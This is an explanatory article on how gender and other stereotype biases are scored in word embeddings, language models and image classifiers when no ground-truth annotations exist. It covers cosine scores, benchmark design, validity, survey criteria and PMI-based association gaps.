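# Measuring stereotypes in models when no ground-truth annotations of bias exist

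## How a bias score is computed from text or from a model

A stereotype is a widely shared belief about a social group, such as that nurses are women or engineers are men. Programs that learn from text also absorb these beliefs. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to quantify them with a bias score, a number that expresses how differently a word, an image label or a whole model relates to two groups. A bias measure is the whole procedure that produces the score, including its word lists, formula and settings. Much of this research concerns gender in English and treats gender as having two values, as do most of the examples here.

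Measurement starts with a corpus, a collection of text or images. Some corpora have annotations, labels that people attach to examples, such as "this sentence expresses a stereotype". The huge corpora that developers use to train language models have no such labels for bias. Ground truth means correct values, obtained independently of a measure, that someone could use to check the measure's output.

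### From words to vectors

The simplest scores start from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for one word. A training program computes the numbers from the words that occur around that word, without being given any definitions. Two algorithms dominate studies of bias.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes an efficient form of the skip-gram algorithm. The algorithm moves through the text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words within a fixed window on either side. The usual version, called negative sampling, simplifies the task to telling a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random. Since "nurse" and "midwife" tend to have similar neighbours, their vectors end up close together.

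*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts instead from counts of how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is roughly the logarithm of the pair's count. In the paper's corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about twelve times as probable near "steam" as near "ice", and "water" was about equally probable near both. Such differences shape the vectors, including differences between the words that occur near "she" and those that occur near "he".

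Hyperparameters, such as the width of the window and the length of the vectors, are settings the researcher chooses rather than values learned in training. A default is the value a software package uses when the user doesn't set one. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, set the vector length to 300 and otherwise kept the defaults, including a window of 5 words for skip-gram and 15 for GloVe.

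Chance also affects the bias score, because the vectors start out as random numbers, which are determined by a number called the random seed. With a different seed, the same text and settings yield somewhat different vectors. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings for each combination of corpus and algorithm, changing only the seed, to see how much the bias scores would change.

### The cosine-difference score

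Cosine similarity expresses how close two vectors are by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This sum is then divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that length doesn't affect the result. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

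A high cosine between "nurse" and "woman" proves little by itself. As Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out, "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to humans. What suggests bias is that the two distances are unequal. The standard score therefore subtracts one from the other. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, write it for a target word x, the word under study, as:

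bias(x) = mean of cos(x, a) over the female words a − mean of cos(x, b) over the male words b

The female list contains "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male list contains their eight male counterparts. Words like these, which stand for a group, are called group words.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of 300, that all had length 1, and that the vector for "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8). With two group words on each side, all values invented:

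| Group word | Vector | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| woman | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| he | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| man | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |

The female mean is 0.88 and the male mean is 0.70, so the score for "nurse" is 0.18. A positive score means the word is closer to the female words, a negative score means it is closer to the male words, and zero means it is equally close to both. The sign is a convention, and Du and colleagues subtract the female cosine from the male one, so a stereotypically female word would have a negative score in their tables.

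It is harder to say whether 0.18 is large, because the score has no natural unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a related formula to project 327 occupation words onto a single "gender direction" in an embedding of Google News text, and found an average absolute cosine of 0.08. They took this to confirm that many occupations had a substantial gender component. On their scale from "she" to "he", "nurse" was the second most female occupation, after "homemaker".

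Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) rescaled the score in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test is modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. It computes the cosine difference for every word in two sets, then divides the difference between the sets' averages by the standard deviation across all the words. For male and female names set against career and family words, they obtained 1.81, while the psychological test on people had given 0.72. They warned against comparing the two figures directly because the "subjects" in their test are words. Other scores use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead of vectors. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance.

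### Scoring language models

An embedding of this kind holds one fixed vector per word, whereas a language model computes a new vector for a word in each sentence. Researchers have adapted the cosine scores to these vectors, but they can also measure bias from the probabilities a model assigns to words or from the text it produces. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's measures by whether they use embeddings, probabilities or generated text.

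The way to get a probability depends on the model. A text-generating model predicts each word from the words before it, so the probability of a sentence follows from the chain rule:

log P(sentence) = sum over all words of log P(word | the words before it)

Suppose a model assigns "The nurse finished her shift" a log probability of −21.3 and "The nurse finished his shift" one of −22.9 (both numbers are invented). The difference is 1.6, and e to the power 1.6 is about 5, so the sentence with "her" is about five times as probable under that model.

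A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by filling in blanks and uses the words on both sides of the gap. It has no chain rule to offer. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. One hides the first word, records the log probability that the model gives to the true word, puts the word back, hides the next one, and at the end adds everything up:

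PLL(sentence) = sum over all words of log P(word | all the other words)

The total can be used to rank one sentence against another, though it is not the probability of the sentence. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) identified that it inflates the scores of unfamiliar words. Models split these words into pieces, and when the procedure hides one piece, the others stay visible and make it easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova hide the later pieces of the word as well, and they found that the choice of scoring method affected results even on tightly matched pairs of sentences. In bias research, a surname or group label that happens to split into pieces could therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

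Sentence-pair measures use many pairs, each matching a stereotyped sentence with a near copy that names another group, as in StereoSet or the 1,508 crowd-written examples of *CrowS-Pairs* (2020). The bias score is usually the share of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped version higher, and a score of half counts as unbiased. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists such pairs as suitable for both masked and text-generating models. However, the score ignores how strongly a model favours one sentence over the other. A model that gives the stereotyped sentence five times the probability of its near copy gets the same mark for that pair as a model that gives it one per cent more. Gallegos and colleagues also caution that ranking sentences in this way can misrepresent a model's behaviour.

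If a model finds "he" more probable than "she" in nearly every sentence, a raw comparison mixes that general preference with the effect of the word "nurse". One remedy is to add up the log-probabilities of only the words that the two sentences share, leaving out the group word. Another, which Gallegos and colleagues call the log-probability bias score, divides each group word's probability by its baseline probability when the occupation is also hidden. Suppose a masked model fills the blank in "___ is a nurse" with "she" at probability 0.6 and "he" at 0.2, and the baselines are 0.2 and 0.4. Relative to the baseline, "she" has tripled and "he" has halved, so the score is log(3) − log(0.5), about 1.79. The uncorrected score is log(0.6/0.2), about 1.10.

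Many commercial models let outsiders see only their output, so researchers have to compute the score from generated text. They give the model an opening such as "The woman worked as", collect the continuations, do the same with "The man worked as", and compare the two sets. They may count the occupations in each set, look for words from a list of insults, or run a classifier, a second program that rates each text for sentiment, toxicity or respect. The continuations they collect depend partly on the sampling temperature, a hyperparameter that governs how often the model picks a less probable next word. The classifier can also make errors. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English, so a score based on such a classifier can reflect the classifier's errors rather than the model's bias.

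### Corpus, model and harm

A score of 0.18 for "nurse" can support quite different claims. One is that "nurse" occurs in the corpus in contexts more like those of "she" than those of "he". Valentini and colleagues aim to measure this kind of bias, which they define as the degree to which the language describing groups or things differs. Their definition does not require the association to be false or unjust. Caliskan and colleagues called some of the associations they recovered "simply veridical" because these matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

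A statement about a model describes its trained vectors or probabilities. It does not necessarily follow from a statement about the corpus, because training can amplify an association in the text, and the context window, vector length and random seed also affect the result.

Gallegos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm to people. Representational harm consists of denigrating or subordinating attitudes towards a group, and includes stereotyping. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a program that screens job applications preserves existing inequities in hiring. Caliskan and colleagues similarly call a problematic association "stereotyped" and reserve "prejudiced" for actions that someone takes because of it.

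The evidence for a general link between bias in embeddings and bias in the applications built on them is poor. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a link, in which a search engine uses an embedding to rank two student web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary, and places John's higher for a query about computer science. But Gallegos and colleagues review several studies that found only weak or inconsistent relationships, and one that found no reliable correlation. They report weak correlations for probability-based scores as well, and advise against using either kind of score alone. Without a separate study of some application, a score of 0.18 is therefore no evidence that any nurse or applicant has been worse off.

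Even the more modest claims about bias in text and models are hard to test, because they lack the human-annotated examples that most of machine learning relies on. To test a spam filter, for instance, an engineer runs it on a thousand messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate and counts the mistakes. If one setting produces 40 errors and another 25, the engineer keeps the second. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that an embedding is much harder to evaluate than a system of this sort, and that defining bias within an embedding is difficult in a similar way.

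Suppose that "nurse" scores 0.18 with a window of 5 words and 0.11 with a window of 15. We can't tell which score is more accurate, or whether either is, because no annotations exist that indicate a word's level of bias. Valentini and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving their hyperparameters at the default values.

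## Why no true bias value exists, and what is used in its place

Ground-truth annotations of bias would be hard to create because it isn't clear what instructions annotators would need. People can read "nurses are always women" and say whether it expresses a stereotype, but they can't tell by reading what bias score "nurse" should have in a particular embedding. A whole model is no easier to label, because annotators can judge only the sentences it has produced, and its bias is a tendency that also covers sentences it hasn't produced yet.

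Even if someone wrote those instructions, the existing labels would still be sparse and might themselves be skewed, and people would still disagree about what bias is.

### Sparse and skewed labels

*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) describes the shortage of labels for images. PASCAL VOC, a benchmark from 2008, had 20 categories, few enough for a person to check each one on every picture. Researchers now commonly use the full set of more than 20,000 ImageNet categories, and checking them all would be very expensive. Many common fairness measures compare a classifier's errors on pictures of men with its errors on pictures of women, which is possible only where somebody has recorded the right answers.

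The gaps in the annotations may be systematic, which would do more harm than random gaps. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, may consistently leave out certain valid tags. Dataset builders may also use another model's predictions to choose which labels people verify, so people rarely check the labels that model rarely predicts. For example, annotators might tag "nurse" in most pictures of women in scrubs but in few pictures of men in scrubs. A classifier that does the same will agree with the annotations and look accurate, while a better one that also recognises the male nurses will appear to make mistakes. Aka and colleagues instead measure how often a model's predicted labels occur together, which requires no annotations.

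Text collections have similar skews. RedditBias is a set of Reddit comments for testing language models. Its compilers were looking for hateful language, so it over-represents groups that harassers often target, including women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and contains too little about majority groups. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* recommends it as a stress test and warns against treating it as representative of the population.

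### An abstract and disputed quantity

Even if the labels were complete and careful, it would still be unclear what they measured. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) addresses this question by distinguishing constructs from operationalizations, as social scientists do. A construct is an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. An operationalization is the observable proxy that researchers measure in its place, such as an IQ test or income. Using a proxy for a construct always requires assumptions, which can be wrong.

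Height makes a useful contrast. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a person's height as

reading = true height + error

Averaging more readings from a sound ruler cancels out random errors, so the average approaches the true height. But averaging can't correct the error that comes from using income to measure socioeconomic status, because a wealthy artist with a low income will score too low no matter how many payslips are included. Bias scores have both kinds of error. Averaging over the 32 embeddings that Du and colleagues trained reduces the noise from random seeds, but it doesn't test the assumption that a difference between two cosines measures bias.

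Jacobs and Wallach add that fairness is "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They argue that many apparent disputes about formulas are really about values. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) also treat bias in natural language processing (NLP) as a construct without an agreed definition. They think research can progress anyway, because psychologists have made progress on intelligence without agreeing on a definition. But they want researchers to state which understanding of bias they are measuring.

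They also warn that a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as biased. They compare bias measures to a test that asks schoolchildren to work out 8!, 9! and 10!, where 8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1. The test separates very good pupils from one another but gives nearly everyone else zero. A bias measure could likewise distinguish high bias from extreme bias but be useless in the middle of the range.

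Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct, and researchers can assess it in several ways without knowing any true values. They can check whether the procedure covers everything the construct includes, which a gender bias score based only on occupations may not. They can also check whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether it predicts related things outside the measure (predictive validity). They also need to check that it isn't measuring something else instead (discriminant validity). Van der Wal's group gives the example of a small model that can't follow the instructions in a bias test. It answers more or less at random, so it treats men and women alike and appears less biased than a larger model. For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their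 scheme to the newer practice of using language models to judge other systems' output.

### The choice of a zero point

A bias score also needs a zero, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose that a model completes "The nurse said that ___ was tired" with "she" 85 times in 100 and with "he" 15 times. Suppose also that 85 per cent of the country's nurses are women, and that people in a survey put the figure at 95 per cent on average. (All these figures are invented.) One can score the model's output against any reference share with the formula

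score = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

where p is the model's share of "she" and q is the share of women in the reference.

| Reference | Share of women | Score for "nurse" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 1.73 | The model leans strongly female |
| Workforce | 85% | 0 | The model has no bias |
| Popular belief | 95% | −1.21 | The model leans less female than the public does |

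The choice of baseline can also change which word ranks as more biased. Suppose the model fills the same blank for "teacher" with "she" 80 times in 100, in a country where 65 per cent of teachers are women. "Teacher" then scores 1.39 when measured from equal shares, which makes it less biased than "nurse", but 0.77 when measured from the workforce, which makes it more biased.

No data can show which reference is right, because each suits a different purpose. Equal shares suit someone who thinks a job title should carry no information about gender. The workforce figure suits someone who wants predictions that match the world, though a model can then reproduce a very unequal labour market and still score zero for bias. A sociologist who uses text to study a culture's beliefs would compare the model with the survey. Equal treatment is not always the aim, either. Van der Wal's group mentions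 systems that detect heart conditions, which need to take a patient's sex into account.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021) use equality as the zero point for bias in *StereoSet*, their benchmark of stereotyped sentences. They want a model to find "Our housekeeper is a Mexican" and "Our housekeeper is an American" equally possible, because any overgeneralised belief can hurt a group. They also tried to collect neutral sentences, which could have marked zero more directly. But crowdworkers found it hard to write neutrally, and other workers often classed their sentences as stereotypes or the opposite of stereotypes. Nadeem and colleagues gave up on neutral sentences. They suspect that stereotypes come to mind so easily that writers tend to use them.

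The ideal score of 50, chosen to represent no bias, applies to the whole test, not to each item. A model gets this score if it prefers the stereotype in half of the items and its opposite in the other half, even if its preference is strong in every item.

### Workforce statistics

Researchers who want to check a measure therefore look for a criterion, an already recorded outside quantity that ought to be related to bias. Workforce statistics are an obvious candidate, since government agencies publish the share of women in each occupation. Several studies, including one by Caliskan and colleagues, have compared bias scores with such figures. The statistics also cover periods with hardly any survey data on beliefs. Garg and colleagues (2018) used the US census in this way in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*.

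But a stereotype is a belief, and it can differ from the actual share of women in a job. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that women may hold most of the posts in an occupation that people still think of as male. A strong stereotype may also attach to an occupation with only a slight imbalance, in which case employment statistics match its direction but understate its strength. If 55 per cent of bakers were women and nearly everyone pictured a man, a measure that captured the stereotype perfectly would look wrong when compared with the workforce, and could score worse than a measure of employment.

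The comparison also requires choosing which workforce to use, because large English corpora mix text from many countries and decades, and the share of women in a profession varies by country and decade. Many stereotypes have nothing to do with occupations, and some concern traits that no agency measures, such as whether members of a religion are "cold" or "untrustworthy".

### Surveys of what people believe

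Surveys come closer to the construct, since they ask about beliefs. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 crowdworkers about 57 identities, including "nurse", "thug" and "toddler". Each respondent rated four identities, and each identity went to 15 respondents. For gender, respondents moved a slider between "Always male" and "Always female". For race, they estimated the percentage of people with that identity who belonged to each of five groups. On average, they estimated that 42.4 per cent of thugs and 47.3 per cent of criminals were Black. Other questions covered age, goodness, strength, activity and links to institutions such as medicine or the family, for a total of seventeen dimensions.

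Joseph and Morgan then tried to recover these answers from twelve published embeddings, using several word lists and formulas. They judged each attempt by its Pearson correlation with the average survey answers, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Across all the attempts, including those on three older survey datasets, the correlation was 0.32.

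Results varied widely around that average. The embeddings reproduced beliefs about gender fairly well and beliefs about race poorly. Garg and colleagues had found the same contrast, with a correlation of 0.65 between embeddings and surveys for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity. Which beliefs Joseph and Morgan measured affected the results more than how they measured them. The choice of embedding could still lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, and the best embedding varied by dimension, with nine of the twelve producing the highest correlation for at least one.

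Much of the contrast between gender and race comes from the list of identities. People's answers about gender vary enormously across a list that contains "mother", "guy" and "lady", so a measure can easily put such words in roughly the right order. Embeddings matched people's answers better on dimensions where the average answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.91 between variation and match. Joseph and Morgan accept that a list of heavily racialised identities with little gender content might reverse the result. A high correlation between embeddings and people's answers therefore partly reflects the choice of words.

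Joseph and Morgan compared people's beliefs with the gender scores that remained in an embedding from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender bias. The correlation was 0.05 for the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, which suggests that the removal had worked, but it was 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own set of identities.

Correlations are also a poor guide to any single word. Joseph and Morgan checked, for each identity, how many of the others an embedding placed on the correct side of it, such as whether it ranked "boy" as younger than the identities that respondents considered older. The embeddings got 74.9 per cent of these comparisons right on the new survey data. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, since it uses only the best method for each dimension. Accuracy was nearly perfect for extreme beliefs and much less predictable for moderate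 ones. For example, the scores captured the association of "thug" and "criminal" with Black people but failed on "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) did a similar study with masked language models in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*. They took 16 pairs of opposite traits from social psychology, such as powerless and powerful or cold and warm, and asked people to place 25 social groups between the two ends of each pair. Because respondents may hide opinions they expect others to disapprove of, the researchers asked how American society views each group and told participants that their own opinions might differ. Some participants replied that they felt unqualified to speak for other people.

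Annotation projects often catch careless workers by including questions with known answers. Cao and colleagues had no known answers, so they tested attention and consistency. Participants had to name the group they had just rated, recall a trait they had marked high and one they had marked low, and rate one group twice with at least 80 per cent agreement. Of the 247 participants, 133 passed. These checks can remove people who clicked at random, but they can't show that the remaining ratings are right.

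Cao and colleagues compared the ratings with several scores for two models, BERT and RoBERTa. They reported Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. The best result, 0.199, came from RoBERTa with a new score they had designed. At that value, the model's ranking matched the participants' on roughly 60 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. With an older score based on vectors, RoBERTa's τ was 0.019. An easier test checked whether the traits a model linked most strongly with a group lay on the same side of the scale as people's ratings. The best scores were right about 65 per cent of the time.

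Even these modest figures were helped by the way templates were selected. To score the models, Cao and colleagues needed sentence templates such as "That [group] is [trait]", and for most of the scores they chose the one or two that best matched a small pilot sample of the human ratings. The four groups in the pilot were also among the 25 in the main comparison, although an appendix gives results without them. The average rating for a group also doesn't show how much participants disagreed. If half of them choose 0 and the other half choose 100, the average is 50, the same as if everyone had chosen 50.

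A weak correlation between a bias measure and a survey is hard to interpret, because the measure may be poor, the model may not have learned what the respondents believe, or the respondents may not have reported their beliefs accurately. Van der Wal's group observes that a model is unlikely to reproduce human bias perfectly, so nobody knows in advance how similar a model and the public should be. Critics also question whether the psychological test that Caliskan and colleagues used as a criterion measures bias in people.

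### Sentences that people recognise as stereotypes

Benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use human judgement by having people write the test sentences. For StereoSet, crowdworkers in the United States wrote items such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). Five other workers then classified the options, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item if at least three agreed. This left 16,995 items, 83 per cent of the original set.

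The meaningless option deals with a problem of validity. A model that chooses at random prefers the stereotype half of the time and so reaches the ideal stereotype score of 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore also record how often a model prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one, and combine the two percentages:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

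The random model has a language score of 50 and a combined score of 50. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40 / 50, or 72. The formula weights language ability and the absence of stereotyping equally, which Nadeem and colleagues state as an assumption.

The workers' agreement shows that several Americans recognise a sentence as a stereotype. This annotates the sentence but doesn't supply a correct score for any model, and the annotation isn't always sound. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) inventories the faults of StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks about pronouns and occupations. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) summarises those that concern StereoSet's format. The sentence meant to counter a stereotype often just negates it, states a fact or says something irrelevant about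 the group. Some pairs compare groups that aren't comparable, or stop being about the group at all. The benchmarks also give little information about which stereotypes they cover, count a mild stereotype as much as a dangerous one, and often leave unclear what a model ought to do.

The item about girls has the first of these faults, because "determined" is not the opposite of "soft" and a person can be both. A model might prefer "soft" because it has learned the stereotype, or because "soft" is more likely in that position whoever the sentence is about. The item counts towards the bias score in either case.

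### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Makovska and colleagues designed WarBias around this critique. It covers stereotypes about military veterans and about internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. They started with 120 explicit claims, mostly from published research and monitoring reports, such as the claim that displaced people "constantly depend on assistance". A Ukrainian language model then turned the claims into 1,007 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence expresses the stereotype, one counters it, and one describes the group in an unrelated situation. Fluent Ukrainian speakers reviewed the sets.

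The reviewers had the most trouble with the countering sentence, which 8.2 per cent of first-round reviews flagged, against 2.3 per cent for the stereotype. Makovska and colleagues revised 284 of the sets, and every revision changed the countering sentence. StereoSet's crowdworkers had struggled similarly with neutral sentences. People seem to find it considerably easier to write a stereotype than a sentence that counters or avoids one.

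Countering sentences were also longer than the stereotypes in 84 per cent of the sets, and each extra word lowers a sentence's probability. Makovska and colleagues therefore compare every sentence with a copy in which the group becomes simply "people":

adjusted score = log P(sentence about the group) − log P(same sentence about "people")

The adjusted score mostly reflects the effect of naming the group. A set counts as stereotyped if this score is higher for the stereotype than for the sentence that counters it.

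WarBias also addresses the complaint that benchmarks treat all stereotypes as equally harmful. Annotators rated how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings ranged from 33 to 91. One of the six models tested, MamayLM-27B, had no clear preference about veterans overall, but it preferred the stereotype in 61.3 per cent of the Ukrainian sets with high-severity claims. The severity ratings are weakly supported, though, because each claim received only two.

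Correct behaviour is easier to define for multiple-choice items, which WarBias also includes. In one item, two people, one of them displaced, have rented separate flats, and the model must identify who damaged the furniture. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "not enough information". Because the text determines the right choice, researchers have a real answer key for each question. They still have to decide how to turn the model's errors into a bias score, and what that score implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

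Other recent work focuses on who defines the stereotypes. Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AfriStereo* that the older benchmarks reflect mostly Western views, so they asked 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria to describe stereotypes in their own words. The answers yielded 1,163 stereotypes, many about ethnic groups that American lists omit, such as the Igbo and the Luo. Nine of the eleven models tested showed a statistically significant preference for the stereotypes over their opposites.

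Local knowledge makes the items more relevant but also skews them. Le Beux and colleagues recruited through social media and personal contacts, so 68 per cent of their volunteers came from Nigeria, about half were between 26 and 35, and most lived in well-connected cities. Most of the WarBias annotators who answered a survey about themselves were aged 18 to 24, and the project did not specifically recruit veterans or displaced people.

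Bias scores can also differ between languages. On WarBias, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotype about displaced people in 36.1 per cent of the Ukrainian sets and 68.6 per cent of the English ones. The items express the same claims, but the English version is a machine translation that no human had yet reviewed, so the difference may come from the translation, the model or both.

### What an imperfect criterion can rule out

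These criteria don't provide a true value for a bias score, but they can give reason to doubt a measure. Models learn patterns in human language, so van der Wal and colleagues expect a valid measure to give higher scores to words that people stereotype. They also expect two measures of the same bias to correlate at least weakly. Few people would trust a measure that ranked "nurse" as more male than "mechanic" if its results conflicted with every survey and set of employment figures.

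An imperfect check can expose a fault, as a case from American health care shows. Some programs select patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, assuming that the costliest patients have the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose work Jacobs and Wallach discuss, compared one program's predictions with separate information about the patients' health. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. The researchers found this error without a record of each patient's true need.

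One can work out how much a criterion constrains a measure. Let r be the correlation between a bias measure and a survey, and s the correlation between the survey and the true bias, which nobody can observe. The correlation between the measure and the true bias must then lie between these two limits:

r × s − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and r × s + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Suppose the survey is a good one, with s = 0.8. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 for gender, which puts the measure's correlation with the true bias between 0.06 and 0.98, so the measure must follow the true bias at least slightly. Their correlation of 0.15 for ethnicity puts it between −0.47 and 0.71, so the measure could be fairly good, worthless or even backwards.

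The weak point is s, because calculating it would require the true values. Researchers therefore have to argue for a figure. If s were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the lower limit for gender would fall to −0.09, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The criterion may also share the measure's errors. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It treats arrests as evidence of crimes, although police make false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, and this agreement would give false reassurance. To guard against this, van der Wal's group recommends comparing measures that use different methods. A cosine score has stronger support if it agrees with employment figures and a survey than if it agrees only with another cosine score, which may have the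 same flaws.

None of these comparisons establishes where the zero point should be. Adding 0.1 to every word's score, or doubling every score, doesn't change the scores' correlation with a survey. A survey can therefore support the claim that "nurse" leans more female than "surgeon", but it can't show that 0.18 is the right value for "nurse", or that a word with a score of zero is free of bias. Researchers could still choose the window width whose scores best reproduce the order of the survey answers, much as Cao and colleagues chose their templates, but they would be tuning the measure to what those respondents reported and would need other data to test it.

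## Measuring associations by counting, without labels

Aka and colleagues count how often an image classifier's predicted labels occur together. This requires no information from outside the model, such as surveys, employment figures or hand-written test sentences.

### From predicted labels to a ranking

For each image, the classifier decides which labels from a long list apply. Suppose one image gets "woman", "bike", "helmet" and "street". Aka and colleagues treat these labels as a "bag of words", a term from text analysis for a collection of words that ignores order and grammar. The bag doesn't record whether the woman is riding the bike or walking past it.

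The classifier predicts the identity labels, "woman" and "man", in the same way as its other labels. For each other label y, the researcher counts the images with y, the images with both y and "woman", and the images with both y and "man". Dividing each count by the total number of images gives the probabilities P(y), P(woman, y) and P(man, y).

An association measure then expresses how closely y goes with each identity label. The bias score, which Aka and colleagues call the association gap, is the difference between the two results:

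gap(y) = association(woman, y) − association(man, y)

Sorting the labels by gap puts those most skewed towards women at one end and those most skewed towards men at the other.

The order depends on the association measure. The simplest one comes from a common fairness criterion called demographic parity:

parity gap = P(y | woman) − P(y | man)

Here P(y | woman) is the share of "woman" images that also have the label y. Another option is PMI, which in symbols is:

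PMI(x, y) = log( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) )

If x and y were unrelated, they would occur together in a share P(x) × P(y) of the images, and their PMI would be 0. When one PMI is subtracted from the other, P(y) cancels out:

PMI gap = log( P(y | woman) / P(y | man) )

So the parity gap subtracts one share from the other, while the PMI gap depends on their ratio.

PMI has no fixed maximum, and rare pairs can reach higher values than common ones. Normalized PMI corrects for this by dividing by the highest value that the pair could reach:

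normalized PMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log P(x, y))

*Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (Role and Nadif, 2011) gives this standard form. It equals 1 if two things occur only together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. The formula needs the minus sign because the logarithm of a probability is negative. Aka and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every score. But their list of labels skewed towards women includes "Lipstick" and "Long Hair", which suggests that they included the minus sign in their calculations. They also tried a version that divides by −log P(y) instead.

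### A common label and a rare one

An invented case shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000,000 images and predicts "woman" for 100,000 and "man" for 200,000. Label A is common and occurs on 60,000 images, 20,000 of them with "woman" and 20,000 with "man". Label B occurs on only 30 images, 20 with "woman" and 4 with "man". With natural logarithms, the gaps are:

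| Measure | Label A | Label B | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.10 | 0.00018 | A |
| PMI | 0.69 | 2.30 | B |
| PMI divided by −log P(x, y) | 0.18 | 0.21 | B |
| PMI divided by −log P(y) | 0.25 | 0.22 | A |

A appears on 20 per cent of the "woman" images and 10 per cent of the "man" images, so its parity gap is 0.10. B's parity gap would be only 0.0003 even if all 30 of its images showed women. PMI does not depend on how common the labels are. It ranks B higher because B is ten times as likely on a "woman" image as on a "man" image, whereas A is only twice as likely. Normalizing PMI makes the two labels' scores almost equal, but which label comes out as more biased depends on the version used.

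B's score also depends on very few images. If the classifier had added or left out "man" on some of them, the gaps would have changed as follows:

| Images with both B and "man" | PMI gap | Gap in PMI divided by −log P(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.08 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 0.31 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.18 |

A single image changes B's PMI gap by 0.2 or 0.3, but it would change A's by about 0.00005. Normalization reduces this effect on B but doesn't eliminate it. Removing the last "man" image raises the normalized gap from 0.31 to 1.18, because a pair that never occurs together gets the minimum score of −1.

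Part of B's gap comes from a negative PMI with "man". The classifier put "man" on 4 of B's 30 images, when 6 would be expected by chance. According to the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, negative values tend to be unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, because they require evidence that two things occur together less often than an already tiny expected number. Negative values are therefore commonly replaced with zero, which would lower B's gap from 2.30 to 1.90.

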